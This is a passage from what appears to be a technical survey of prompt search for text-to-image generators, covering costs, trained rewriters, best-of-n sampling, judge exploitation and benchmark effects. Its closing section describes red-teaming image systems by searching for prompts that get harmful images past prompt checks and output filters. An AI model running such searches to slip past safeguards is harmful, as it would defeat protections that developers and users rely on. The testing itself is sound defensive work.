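| VGD with Llama 2, which can't see the image | 0.493 | 0.670 | 0.506 | 0.735 |
| VGD with LLaVA-1.5, which can | 0.573 | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.769 |

The paper describes VGD with LLaVA-1.5 as the best method on all four collections, but PEZ is clearly ahead on the CelebA portraits with 32-token prompts. PEZ also beats VGD with Llama 2 on every collection at that length. With 64 tokens, VGD with Llama 2 improves and PEZ gets worse, so VGD leads on every collection except CelebA. Most of VGD's advantage at 32 tokens comes from using LLaVA-1.5, which takes the target image as input.

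*Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for PEZ. It tested four earlier methods with three generators and three image collections. PEZ had the lowest image similarity in all nine combinations, and BLIP captions beat it every time. This agrees with Williams and colleagues' finding that a plain captioner is hard to beat.

However, one result suggests that PEZ wasn't running properly. PEZ is designed to maximise CLIP similarity to the target images, but its prompts had the lowest similarity, between 0.209 and 0.218. BLIP's captions scored between 0.264 and 0.273. Liu, Deng and colleagues may have used different CLIP models for the search and the evaluation, or the search may have stopped too early.

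The same comparison includes PH2P, which calculates gradients through the generator instead of through CLIP. It compares the generator's predicted noise at selected steps, so it doesn't have to produce complete images during the search. PH2P beat PEZ in all nine combinations, which would support the view that CLIP was the weak point. But Kim, Bae and colleagues found that PEZ beat PH2P on all four of their collections, including by 0.687 to 0.589 on MS COCO. The two papers used different generators and probably different settings, and it remains unclear whether a gradient through the generator gives better prompts.

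Liu, Deng and colleagues' own method achieved much higher similarity than any of these, mainly because it runs the generator backwards to find noise from which the target image could have come. This raised the similarity on DiffusionDB images from 0.807, almost identical to VGD's 0.806, to 0.928. Running the generator backwards requires its weights but no gradient with respect to the prompt. The recovered noise carries the layout of the target image, so the higher similarity doesn't show that the prompt describes the image better.

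A black-box search can also use gradients to train its own prompt writer. *PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small trainable module to a captioning model and trains the module by reinforcement learning. The captioner writes a prompt, the generator makes an image from it, and the reward is the image's similarity to the target. Gradients pass through the added module but not through the generator. A second stage then mutates the prompt to recover style details. Li and colleagues report CLIP similarities of up to 0.958 and better results than every method they compared it with, on four generators including FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

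Neither these comparisons nor PromptEvolver's with PEZ and STEPS ran a gradient method and a black-box search on a current generator with the same language model and number of images. DPO-Diff's small 2024 experiment is still the closest to a fair test.

### Access, speed and usable prompts

Some gradient-based methods work without the generator's weights. PEZ needs only CLIP's weights, which anyone can download, so a user of a closed service can run PEZ locally and submit the finished prompt. DPO-Diff and PH2P need the generator's weights, though DPO-Diff's evolutionary stage can run by itself on a closed service.

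Liu, Deng and colleagues measured how long each method took per image:

| Method | Where it gets a gradient | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP caption | nowhere | 11 seconds |
| VGD | nowhere | 16 seconds |
| PEZ | CLIP | 191 seconds |
| PH2P | the generator | 9.8 hours |

The first three methods don't generate images during the search, so their times are a poor guide to how long a search that does would take. PromptEvolver, which generates up to 180 images for each target, took 381 seconds in Buchnick and colleagues' own tests. Some gradient-free searches also need a lot of computation. BGPS needs about 20,000 passes through the denoising network for each prompt, which took 2.4 minutes on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

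Readable prompts matter most when someone wants to change the picture afterwards. Kim, Bae and colleagues edited recovered prompts to specify four wolves. The edit worked with VGD's prompt but not with PEZ's, which was a string of loosely related tokens.

Readable prompts may also work better on other generators. In He and colleagues' comparison, PEZ matched PRISM on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but did much worse than PRISM on DALL-E 3, whose built-in prompt rewriter may not process PEZ's fragments well. But in Liu, Deng and colleagues' tests, PEZ's similarity on MS COCO was between 0.712 and 0.729 with all three downloadable generators, so its prompts don't necessarily fail on a different model.

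## When is prompt search worth its cost?

A search generates and judges new images for every request, so the time and money it takes depend mainly on how many prompts it tries and how many images it makes from each. The table shows both for five methods at their main settings. For every method, it assumes 11.7 seconds per image, the time Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured for FLUX.1-dev in *Agentic Flow Steering and Parallel Rollout Search for Spatially Grounded Text-to-Image Generation*. The price of 5 cents an image is only an illustration, since real prices vary with the model, size and quality.

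| Method | Images for one request | Calls that write prompts or advice | Generation time at 11.7 seconds an image | Cost at 5 cents an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT2I | up to 30 rounds × 5 prompts × 4 = 600 | up to 30 | 2 hours | $30 |
| RATTPO | 20 rounds × 8 prompts × 10 = 1,600 | about 96 | 5.2 hours | $80 |
| PromptEvolver | 60 prompts × 3 = 180 | about 56 | 35 minutes | $9 |
| GenPilot | 10 rounds × 20 prompts × 1 = 200 or more | 200 or more | 39 minutes | $10 |
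| TARA | at most 2 | a handful | 23 seconds | $0.10 |

The last two columns leave out the critic, which can be a large part of the work. "Three red cups on a blue table" has six DSG questions, so judging 1,600 images of it could take 9,600 answers. Searches guided by DSG often stop earlier because they end when a prompt gets a perfect score.

The researchers' own runs were faster than the table suggests. RATTPO mostly used SDXL-Turbo, which makes a small image in a single denoising step. PromptEvolver's whole search took 381 seconds, and TARA took about 16 seconds per request. Ye, Liu and colleagues timed GenPilot only at reduced settings, from 29 seconds for one round with one candidate to 128 seconds for seven rounds with three. Even the largest of these runs tried about a tenth as many prompts as the main experiments. Analysis and rewriting took between 48% and 70% of the time, so a faster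 image generator would speed up only part of the search.

Much of the search also brings little improvement. In the RATTPO experiments of Kim, Cha and colleagues, the first 80 of 160 prompts produced 91% of the final gain on ImageReward, 94% on DSG, 91% on LLMGrader and 82% on ViPer.

### Training a rewriter once

A developer who expects many requests can do the compute-intensive work in advance. For Promptist, an early example, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022, *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*) started with GPT-2, a small language model, and 90,000 prompts that people had published on the Lexica website. They made simpler versions of each prompt, for instance by removing style words, and trained the model to restore the full prompt from them. This supervised stage took three hours on four V100 graphics processors.

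Reinforcement learning then took two and a half days on 32 V100s, or 80 GPU-days. The model wrote new prompts, Stable Diffusion made three images from each, and training made prompts with a high average reward more likely. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the supervised model, the reward for an image was

$$r = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{user}}) + \min(20c - 5.6,\; 0)$$

where $a_{\text{new}}$ and $a_{\text{user}}$ are predicted beauty scores for images from the new prompt and the user's prompt, and $c$ is the CLIP similarity between the new image and the user's prompt. The second term is zero once $c$ reaches 0.28, so beyond that point only beauty counts.

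On prompts from DiffusionDB, Promptist raised the average beauty score from 5.47 to 6.26 but lowered the similarity between image and request from 0.28 to 0.26. This exchange increases the reward, because the gain in beauty adds 0.79 and the loss of similarity subtracts only about 0.4. This helps explain why, in later tests, Promptist's images often matched the request less well than images from the user's own prompt.

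Kim, Cha and colleagues compared the best of 16 Promptist rewrites with the best of 160 RATTPO prompts. Promptist achieved 78% of RATTPO's gain on LLMGrader and 74% on ImageReward, but only 44% on DSG and 18% on ViPer. On LLMGrader and ImageReward, its 16 rewrites also beat 160 untrained paraphrases. A trained rewriter such as Promptist can therefore compete with a search such as RATTPO when the goal resembles the rewriter's training reward, but it does much worse when the goal is to match one person's taste.

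Ye, Ye and colleagues trained StruPO, a 2026 prompt editor that deletes, reorders and inserts words, to keep the requested objects and relations as well as to improve appearance. Their reinforcement learning used 24,000 prompts, with four edits of each prompt and three images per edit. If the training went through the prompts once, it needed 288,000 images, as many as 180 full RATTPO searches or 480 full OPT2I searches. A service with thousands of users would soon generate more images than that if it ran a full search for each prompt.

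Once trained, StruPO generates one image to check which words describe visible objects, edits the prompt once, and generates the final image. That makes two images per request, which is also TARA's maximum, so training StruPO saves images only when the alternative is a search that generates more than two.

A prompt rewriter is worth more if it also works on newer generators. StruPO was trained using images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without retraining, it scored 76.9 on FLUX.1-dev for how well images showed the requested objects and relations, compared with 71.8 for Promptist and 67.0 for a fixed list of style words. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it led Promptist by only 0.3 points. When people compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they thought StruPO's image matched the prompt better in 36% of cases and Promptist's in 27%, with the rest tied.

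### Why search results can train a rewriter

A search records the user's prompt, the rewrites it tried and their scores. A model can learn from this record by imitating the best rewrites and by comparing them with the bad ones.

In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first trained an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 104,000 pairs of simple and improved prompts, along with examples of how to judge images. The model then produced eight rewrites of each new prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated an image from each, and the same vision-language model scored the images. The highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites became a training pair, unless their scores were equal. They did this twice, with 10,000 and then 20,000 training examples.

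The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y_w$ the better rewrite and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability the rewriter assigns to a rewrite, and $\pi_0$ is that probability before this round of training. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better rewrite and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. The rewriter learns which wordings to favour without a gradient through the image generator.

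The predicted beauty score rose from 5.50 for the original prompts to 5.95 after supervised training and 6.59 after both rounds of preference training. CLIP similarity to the request, which also fell with Promptist, dropped from 0.27 to 0.24. Volunteers preferred the final model's images to the supervised model's about 55% of the time.

The model's own feedback hardly improved its ability to judge images. Its accuracy on a test of human preferences rose from 48.0% to 66.1% with supervised training, then only to 66.4% after the first preference round. Training the rewriter on the model's scores can also teach it to optimise for judgements that are wrong about a third of the time.

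An ablation of StruPO shows that learning from scored images improves on imitation alone. The version that only copied good prompts scored 74.0 for objects and relations on Lexica, and adding reinforcement learning from images raised the score to 80.7.

Search results are noisy training data because a rewrite can win a comparison through a lucky noise sample. StruPO reduces this risk by averaging scores over three images per edit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues averaged three of the judge's scores, which evens out the judge's inconsistency but doesn't correct for a lucky image. Training on many prompts also helps, because the wordings that win by luck vary between prompts, while those that suit the generator recur. However, this means the rewriter learns general patterns and can't identify what went wrong in a particular image.

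*PromptRL* (2026) trains the rewriter and the generator together. The rewriter varies the prompts during training, which gives the generator more to explore, and it continues to improve prompts after training. Joint training requires access to the generator's weights.

### Making more images from the same prompt

A user can also leave the prompt alone, generate several images and keep the best. If each image has a probability $q$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $n$ images is right is

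$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each image has a probability $q$ = 30% of success, at least one of eight images succeeds 94% of the time. With $q$ = 2%, this falls to 15%, and even generating 100 images raises it to only 87%.

Suppose a search uses 160 images to find a wording that raises $q$ from 2% to 30%. The search isn't worthwhile for one good picture, which would take only 50 images on average with the original prompt. Getting 20 good pictures would take about 1,000 images with the original prompt, but about 227 with the new one, including those used in the search. A search is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when someone will reuse the prompt, such as for a series of advertisements.

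*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured which faults can be fixed by generating more images. It compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, using 398 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. The study therefore isn't a direct test of prompt search.

About four fifths of the prompts did not specify a position. On these, a person looking through up to three ordinary images found a correct one about as often as a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct. On prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%.

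The fine-tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the ordinary one missed in 128 tries. With 1,024 tries, the ordinary model solved half of them. Generating more images therefore fixes many faults with little compute, but some difficult layouts need so many images that changing the prompt or the generator may be the only practical option.

Generating several images also means having to choose the best one. Over all 398 prompts, a picker that never missed a correct image would need about eight ordinary images to match one from the fine-tuned model. When a vision-language model chose from 16 images, its choices were still 9.3 percentage points behind the fine-tuned model according to the two automatic judges, and 5.5 and 6.5 points behind in two checks by people.

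Bhatnagar calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning would begin to save compute overall after about 134,000 prompts, compared with generating 16 images per prompt. By the same arithmetic, the saving would begin after about 1,300 prompts when compared with a search that generates 1,600 images per prompt. Fine-tuning is possible only with access to the generator's weights.

Few studies directly compare searching for a better prompt with generating more images from the original one. In Mañas and colleagues' test with 600 images per method, OPT2I's best images scored higher than the best from the user's own prompt. GenPilot also beat choosing among images from an unchanged prompt, but its developers do not show that both methods used the same number of images. The main comparisons for RATTPO, PromptEvolver and TARA do not include an unchanged-prompt baseline at a matched budget.

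### Searching the noise

A program that can set the starting noise can search for a better sample instead of drawing at random. Chang and Ye's method, ZeNOVA, used 400 or 800 scored images per prompt, depending on the task. On SDXL-Turbo, it raised the GenEval score from 0.538 to 0.733, while random draws reached 0.723. Across five tasks and two generators, random draws achieved 73% to 98% of ZeNOVA's gain. The paper doesn't clearly state how many random draws it used, so the two methods may not have scored the same number of images.

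ZeNOVA's advantage was larger on some tasks, such as counting on SDXL-Turbo, where the average error was 28.4 objects with ordinary noise, 2.9 with random draws and 0.55 with ZeNOVA. Such a search can be worthwhile for one important picture, but it has to start again for each new scene, because noise that works well for one prompt has no particular advantage with another. The search also can't be done on a service that hides the seed.

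Chang and Ye did not compare ZeNOVA with prompt search. A user could combine the two by first finding a good wording and then looking for a good noise sample for the final picture.

### Correcting the image while it forms

All the methods so far finish an image before judging it. Chen and colleagues' AFS-Search checks an unfinished one, so it can correct a fault without starting again. It works inside FLUX.1-dev, which moves from noise to an image along a nearly straight path. The program can therefore estimate the finished picture from an intermediate state:

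$$\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v_t$$

where $z_t$ is the current state, $v_t$ is the direction of change that the generator predicts, and $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, all in the generator's compressed form.

A vision-language model first rewrites the prompt. After 40% of the generation, it checks the estimated picture for faults such as a wrong count or position. The program then runs three continuations for a few steps each: one unchanged, one with added noise, and one that uses a gradient to correct the faulty area. The vision-language model chooses which one to finish. If the final image still scores badly, the program revises the prompt and starts again.

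On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of attributes and relations, the full version raised FLUX.1-dev's average from 0.477 to 0.675 and its spatial score from 0.275 to 0.625. It took 62.3 seconds per image, compared with 11.7 for ordinary generation. A faster version with a smaller vision-language model averaged 0.622 and took 32.5 seconds per image.

The full version of AFS-Search takes about as long as generating five ordinary images. Chen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the best of five ordinary images, or any of the searches in the cost table. The initial rewriting step may also account for some of the gain. Still, the large improvement in spatial relations is interesting, because these were the faults that generating more images didn't fix in Bhatnagar's study. Customers of a closed service can't use AFS-Search, since it needs the intermediate states and a gradient.

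### What is left when a service rewrites prompts?

Services that rewrite the customer's prompt before generating an image may already have made the cheapest improvement, so a customer who adds an ordinary rewriter may pay for it twice.

In the GenPilot experiments, ordinary prompt engineering added almost nothing for either DALL-E 3, which expands prompts itself, or FLUX.1 schnell, which users can run without a rewriter. DALL-E 3's small gain therefore doesn't show that its built-in rewriting had left no room for improvement.

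Feedback from images may still help, because a service that rewrites a prompt before generating anything has no image to check for mistakes. For example, people rated DALL-E 3's images higher after feedback from GPT-4V, even with the built-in prompt expansion running. A search can also optimise for a goal that the service's rewriting doesn't take into account, such as one customer's taste or similarity to a reference picture.

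A text-to-image service that rewrites prompts before generating images can undo the wording a search found. A prompt that took hundreds of images to find could also become less effective after an update to the rewriter or the generator.

No published test compares any of the prompt searches in the cost table with a baseline of equal budget on a current service with its own prompt rewriting switched on. Such a test would be easy to design. OpenAI's service can return several images per request, so the baseline could use the whole budget on images from the user's original prompt, and the critic used in the search could choose the best one.

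## Does a higher score mean a better image?

Most evidence that prompt search works is higher scores, but a search can raise a score without improving the image. It may find images that the judge scores too highly, change what the user asked for, or return a prompt whose images happened to come out well.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

A search keeps whatever scores highest, so it tends to find images that the scoring model overrates. In an example from Mañas and colleagues, the prompt asked for a bowl of tomatoes next to a flower, the generator drew a bouquet made of tomatoes, and the question-answering model counted the bouquet as a flower. If some wording reliably produced tomato bouquets, OPT2I would treat it as a success and write more prompts like it.

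Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means pushing an imperfect score so high that the result gets worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. Researchers have mostly studied it in generators trained by reinforcement learning. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training score and a separate preference score rose together at first, but later the separate score stalled or fell. The generator had begun to add people who weren't in the prompt, and to drift towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a style. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports a similar case with HPSv3, a newer version of the Human Preference Score. The prompt specified only a chef's hat behind a snowball, but the trained generator added a person and still scored highly. In *GDRO* (2026), training for legible text produced a perfect score from the text reader, but the writing dominated the image and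 other details disappeared.

Searches over the starting noise have the same problem. *MIRA* (2025) tested an existing gradient method with a prompt for a black animal and a reward for brightness. After 50 steps, the method had turned the picture unnaturally white. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) shows the same method adding strange fine-grained patterns to raise PickScore.

None of these studies searched over prompts. A prompt search is less likely to produce odd textures, because it can only choose among images that an unchanged generator makes from text. But a few words are enough to add an attractive person or an anime style. A direct test would track both the search's own score and people's ratings as the search budget grows, to see whether they diverge.

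Even a judge that agrees with people overall may choose poorly among outputs for the same request. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point about judges of text. An image judge could agree with people across a benchmark simply because both rate pictures of a bird on a branch above pictures of 15 identical objects. A search needs the judge to rank images of the same request, which is harder. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), vision-language models chose among three or four images for prompts about particular cultures, and sometimes returned a below-average image when a clearly better one was available.

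### Changing the request

A rewritten prompt can also drift from what the user meant. Kim, Cha and colleagues used a language model to check 64 difficult prompts for changes of meaning after optimisation for DSG. The table gives their full results, as the percentage of prompts in which the model found a change. PAG, like Promptist, is a rewriter trained in advance.

| What changed | Promptist | PAG | OPT2I | EvoPrompt | Paraphrasing | RATTPO |
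|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 7.8 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Objects | 15.6 | 37.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attributes | 14.1 | 35.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counts | 7.8 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations | 12.5 | 31.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A figure of 1.6% corresponds to a single prompt. Paraphrasing did as well as RATTPO, so the low drift probably comes from instructing a capable language model to keep the meaning, not from anything specific to RATTPO.

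The test was also lenient, because the judge was instructed to ignore added details that were compatible with the original prompt. When RATTPO turned "a car drives on a road" into a cream-coloured car among lavender fields, that did not count as drift, although a user who had a city street in mind would disagree. A rewrite could also leave out a number if it didn't imply a different one, so dropping "three" from "three red cups" could pass.

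Another option is to measure the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the two prompts. *DiSCO* (2026), which adds text to prompts to make the images safer, reports similarities between 0.84 and 0.92 and concludes that the prompts keep their meaning. CLIP is weak at handling word order, so the similarity might hardly change if a rewrite swapped the colours of the cups and the table.

### Picking a lucky prompt

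Suppose a search tries 160 prompts that are all equally good, with a true average score of 0.60. Changing the seed typically moves an image's score by 0.10 (one standard deviation), so the average of ten images has a random error of 0.10/√10, or about 0.032. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected score of the best of $K$ prompts is

$$0.60 + 0.032\,\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ random errors, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.03 for four prompts, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.67 for 160. The next table shows the score that the winner would appear to have.

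| Images per prompt | Best of 4 prompts | Best of 16 | Best of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

With ten images per prompt, the search appears to have gained 0.08, although no prompt is better than any other. If the program makes ten images from the winning prompt with fresh seeds, their expected average is 0.60. That average still has a random error of 0.032, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

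Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Real prompts do differ in quality, and then only part of the winner's lead is luck. A formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, gives the expected overstatement, which for independent errors is

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

where $e$ is the random error of each score and $s$ is the spread in the prompts' true quality. If both are 0.032, the best of 160 prompts appears to score 0.72 but is really worth about 0.66, so half of its lead over the average prompt is luck. Using the same seeds for every prompt reduces $e$, but over many rounds the search may fit its wording to those particular seeds.

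In Hu and Tang's experiments on text tasks, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it did better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. GEPA's scores were also inflated. With 16 validation questions, its score rose by 38.8 points on one classification task, where the real improvement was 19.2, and by 18.8 points on another, where the real improvement was 1.2.

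The seeds in an image search serve much the same purpose as these questions, so ten seeds are a small test set. The overstatement may be much larger or smaller for images, though, because it depends on how much the scores vary.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not reliably improve the results. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the measured gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

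### New seeds and different judges

RATTPO measures its published gains on ten seeds that the search never used, so the gains aren't inflated by choosing a prompt that scored well by luck. OPT2I doesn't describe using separate seeds for its main results, so its gains may be somewhat inflated, as may those of the paraphrasing baseline.

One result in the RATTPO experiments looks like the winner's curse. When the paraphrasing baseline selected from 160 prompts instead of 80, its DSG score on unseen seeds fell from 0.621 to 0.617. On the seeds used to choose the winner, adding prompts can never lower the best score. Some of the extra prompts apparently won only by luck on those seeds, although a drop this small could itself be chance.

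The RATTPO experiments also scored the final images with judges that the search had not used:

| Score used in the search | User's prompt | RATTPO | Held-out judge | User's prompt | RATTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.813 | 1.191 | HPSv2.1 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DSG | 0.475 | 0.650 | DSG with another question-answering model | 0.504 | 0.635 |

On DSG, about three-quarters of the gain remained when the second model scored the images. It answered the same questions as the first model, so it would also miss faults that no question covers. HPSv2.1 and ImageReward use different scales, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared. Both were trained on people's choices between images and may share some biases.

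A held-out judge can also miss the same errors as the judge that guided the search. Bhatnagar found evidence of this when one vision-language model picked the best of 16 images and a model from another family judged the picks. The second model approved 34.7% of the picks that people considered wrong, but only 18.8% of the wrong images from a fine-tuned generator, where no model had selected the images. Picking the best of 16 may favour images with errors that vision-language models tend to miss. Some of the difference may also come from using two different generators.

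This was enough to change the result. People judged the picked images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the fine-tuned generator's images, but the second model rated the two about equal. A judge based on an object detector overstated the difference, at 10.8 points. Bhatnagar recommends using a different kind of judge for the final evaluation than for the selection, or checking the selected images by hand. RATTPO's two question-answering models are of the same kind, so some of the confirmed gain could still come from mistakes they share.

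### Quality, variety and human ratings

Mañas and colleagues checked whether OPT2I reduced image quality or variety while improving the match to the prompt. They generated four images from each of 2,000 prompts before and after optimisation and compared them with real photographs. FID measures the overall distance from the photographs, so lower is better. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real images that the generated ones cover. The table shows the results with Llama 2.

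| Generator | Prompts | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM-2.1 | User's | 34.6 | 81.6 | 47.2 |
| LDM-2.1 | Optimised for DSG | 33.3 | 79.0 | 54.4 |
| LDM-2.1 | Optimised for noun-phrase CLIPScore | 34.6 | 70.7 | 55.6 |
| CDM-M | User's | 41.2 | 82.2 | 38.8 |
| CDM-M | Optimised for DSG | 39.9 | 79.6 | 39.9 |
| CDM-M | Optimised for noun-phrase CLIPScore | 39.8 | 77.1 | 45.4 |

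FID stayed the same or improved, so there was no general loss of quality. The images became more varied, but fewer of them looked like real photographs, especially after optimisation for CLIPScore. Some rewrites changed the artistic style, which probably explains part of this.

These measures describe thousands of images together and don't show whether a particular user got a better picture. Human ratings are better evidence. People preferred TARA's images to those from the original prompts, for example, and rated DALL-E 3's images higher after feedback from GPT-4V, so some of the improvement is real. PromptEvolver shows most clearly how much a score can overstate an improvement, because it led by a wide margin on the similarity measures but only narrowly when volunteers chose. The RATTPO and ConceptMix++ results rely entirely on automatic judges.

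### Optimised prompts in benchmarks

Benchmarks usually give every generator the same fixed prompts. In July 2025, *ConceptMix++* argued that this understates what generators can do, because a low score may reflect unsuitable wording. It tested three generators on an existing benchmark, ConceptMix, in which each prompt combines two to eight requirements, such as an object, a number, a texture or a size. An image succeeds only if it meets all of them.

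GPT-4o examined one image from the current prompt, gave the probability that each requirement was met, and explained any failure. The score was the product of these probabilities. GPT-4o then wrote a new prompt based on the best one so far and the full history. After five rounds, the generator made five new images from the best prompt for the final evaluation.

One prompt described four black cows with a glass texture and one tiny rose. The first image had three solid-looking cows and a rose nearly as tall as they were. The final prompt described how light should pass through the cows and specified a much smaller rose, separate from them. The new image met all six requirements.

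The table shows average scores before and after optimisation, where 1 would mean that every image met every requirement.

| Generator | 2 requirements | 4 requirements | 6 requirements | 8 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 0.824 → 0.882 | 0.460 → 0.605 | 0.207 → 0.313 | 0.085 → 0.127 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.736 → 0.877 | 0.351 → 0.512 | 0.157 → 0.277 | 0.067 → 0.123 |
| Playground v2.5 | 0.732 → 0.831 | 0.241 → 0.351 | 0.062 → 0.116 | 0.003 → 0.019 |

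The generators stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. DALL-E 3's lead over Stable Diffusion shrank at all seven levels of difficulty and almost disappeared on the easiest prompts, while Stable Diffusion's lead over Playground grew at all seven. Fixed prompts therefore seem to have understated Stable Diffusion's ability the most. The gains also varied by type of requirement. Stable Diffusion improved by more than 12 points on size and on spatial relations, while counting hardly improved for any generator.

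In a test with DALL-E 3, running up to 15 rounds of prompt optimisation gave no consistent benefit over five. *ConceptMix++* suggests that a good image found during the search may have been due to luck, and that later rounds may fit the prompt to particular images. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) also found that further rounds of feedback soon stopped helping once the main errors were fixed.

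GPT-4o judged the images both during the search and at the end, so the search might have favoured prompts that benefited from its particular mistakes. When InternVL3-8B guided the search and GPT-4o did only the final scoring, the Stable Diffusion and Playground results barely changed. The DALL-E 3 score fell from 0.419 to 0.386, still above the 0.292 for the original prompts. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on using the same judge twice, though GPT-4o could still have given bad images high scores.

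*ConceptMix++* also includes an equal-budget test. The best of five images from successively revised prompts scored higher than the best of five from the original prompt, for all three generators and at every level. Here GPT-4o both chose the best image and scored it, so the scores for both the revised and original prompts are probably too high.

### Is the optimiser part of the score?

The main objection to this kind of benchmark is that it no longer tests the generator alone. In *ConceptMix++*, GPT-4o was given the list of requirements when it rewrote the prompts, and the final marking used the same list. A language model can also supply knowledge that the generator lacks, as it did in Chu and colleagues' question-card experiment.

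The score also depends on which prompt rewriter is used. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) tested several on the same generator. The users' original requests scored 54.36, while four of the rewriters raised the score to between 59.90 and 62.17. If two developers used different rewriters, a two-point difference between their generators might come entirely from the rewriters. But in an image-editing test by *PromptRL*, adding a rewriter to FLUX.1-Kontext without training the two together lowered the score from 1.19 to 1.01.

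*Boogu-Image-0.1* defends adapting prompts to each generator, arguing that different generators need different rewriters, so a shared prompt favours whichever generator it suits. The argument is reasonable when comparing finished services, many of which rewrite prompts anyway. It is weaker when comparing the generators themselves, or when predicting what someone will get by typing an ordinary request.

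A benchmark could publish both scores, along with the rewriter and the number of tries. It could also give every generator the same set of improved prompts. In *ConceptMix++*, prompts optimised for Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave DALL-E 3 about 85% of the gain it got from prompts optimised for it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from clearer wording that helps more than one generator, although prompts optimised for DALL-E 3 transferred less well.

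## How are these searches used to test the safety of image generators?

A program that searches for prompts to produce better images can also search for prompts that produce harmful ones. Developers use this in red-teaming, where they look for inputs that make a system produce forbidden output so that they can fix the fault. The loop of proposing, generating, judging and updating stays the same, but the score measures harm.

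### The parts of a guarded image system

A guarded system can stop a harmful image at three points. A check on the prompt can refuse the request before the generator runs. Developers can also train the generator for safety by removing harmful pictures from the training data, or by adjusting the weights later so that an unsafe request produces a harmless picture. Finally, a check on the finished image can withhold it from the user.

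OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a series of safety checks. A language model first compares the request with the company's policies. A second model, trained to reason about safety, checks the text and any pictures the user supplied, then checks the new image before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion's downloadable safety filter is much simpler. It compares the image's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of unsafe topics and blocks the image if they are too similar.

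A test of the whole system therefore has three possible outcomes. When OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst with prompts designed to break its policies, 77.0% led to a safe image, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. Each layer's contribution depended on the subject. For sexual content, the system blocked 89.1% of prompts and gave a safe image for 10.4%, while for political content it blocked 9.2% and gave a safe image for 90.4%.

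These results apply to a fixed set of prompts, which is useful for comparing versions of a system but can only reveal faults that someone thought to test for. A search can find other faults because it chooses each new prompt based on the system's earlier responses.

### Reversing the objective

To improve an image, a search looks for the prompt with the highest average score among those that keep the user's meaning. In a safety test, the score $S$ measures harm instead, and the search chooses from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of prompts that the test allows. The faults it looks for are

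$$\mathcal{F} = \{\,p \in \mathcal{C} : S(G(p,\epsilon)) \ge \tau\,\}$$

where $G$ is the whole guarded system, $\epsilon$ is the noise sample and $\tau$ is the score at which an image counts as harmful. The search tries to find as much of $\mathcal{F}$ as it can within a fixed number of queries.

*DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition, in which neither a blocked request nor a safe image counts as a fault. The paper points out that nobody can observe the true verdict directly, because judgements of harm vary between people, contexts and cultures. The program has to use an image detector's score instead.

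A tester also wants to find many faults, whereas someone improving a picture needs only one good prompt. Testers cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{28}$ prompts of seven words.

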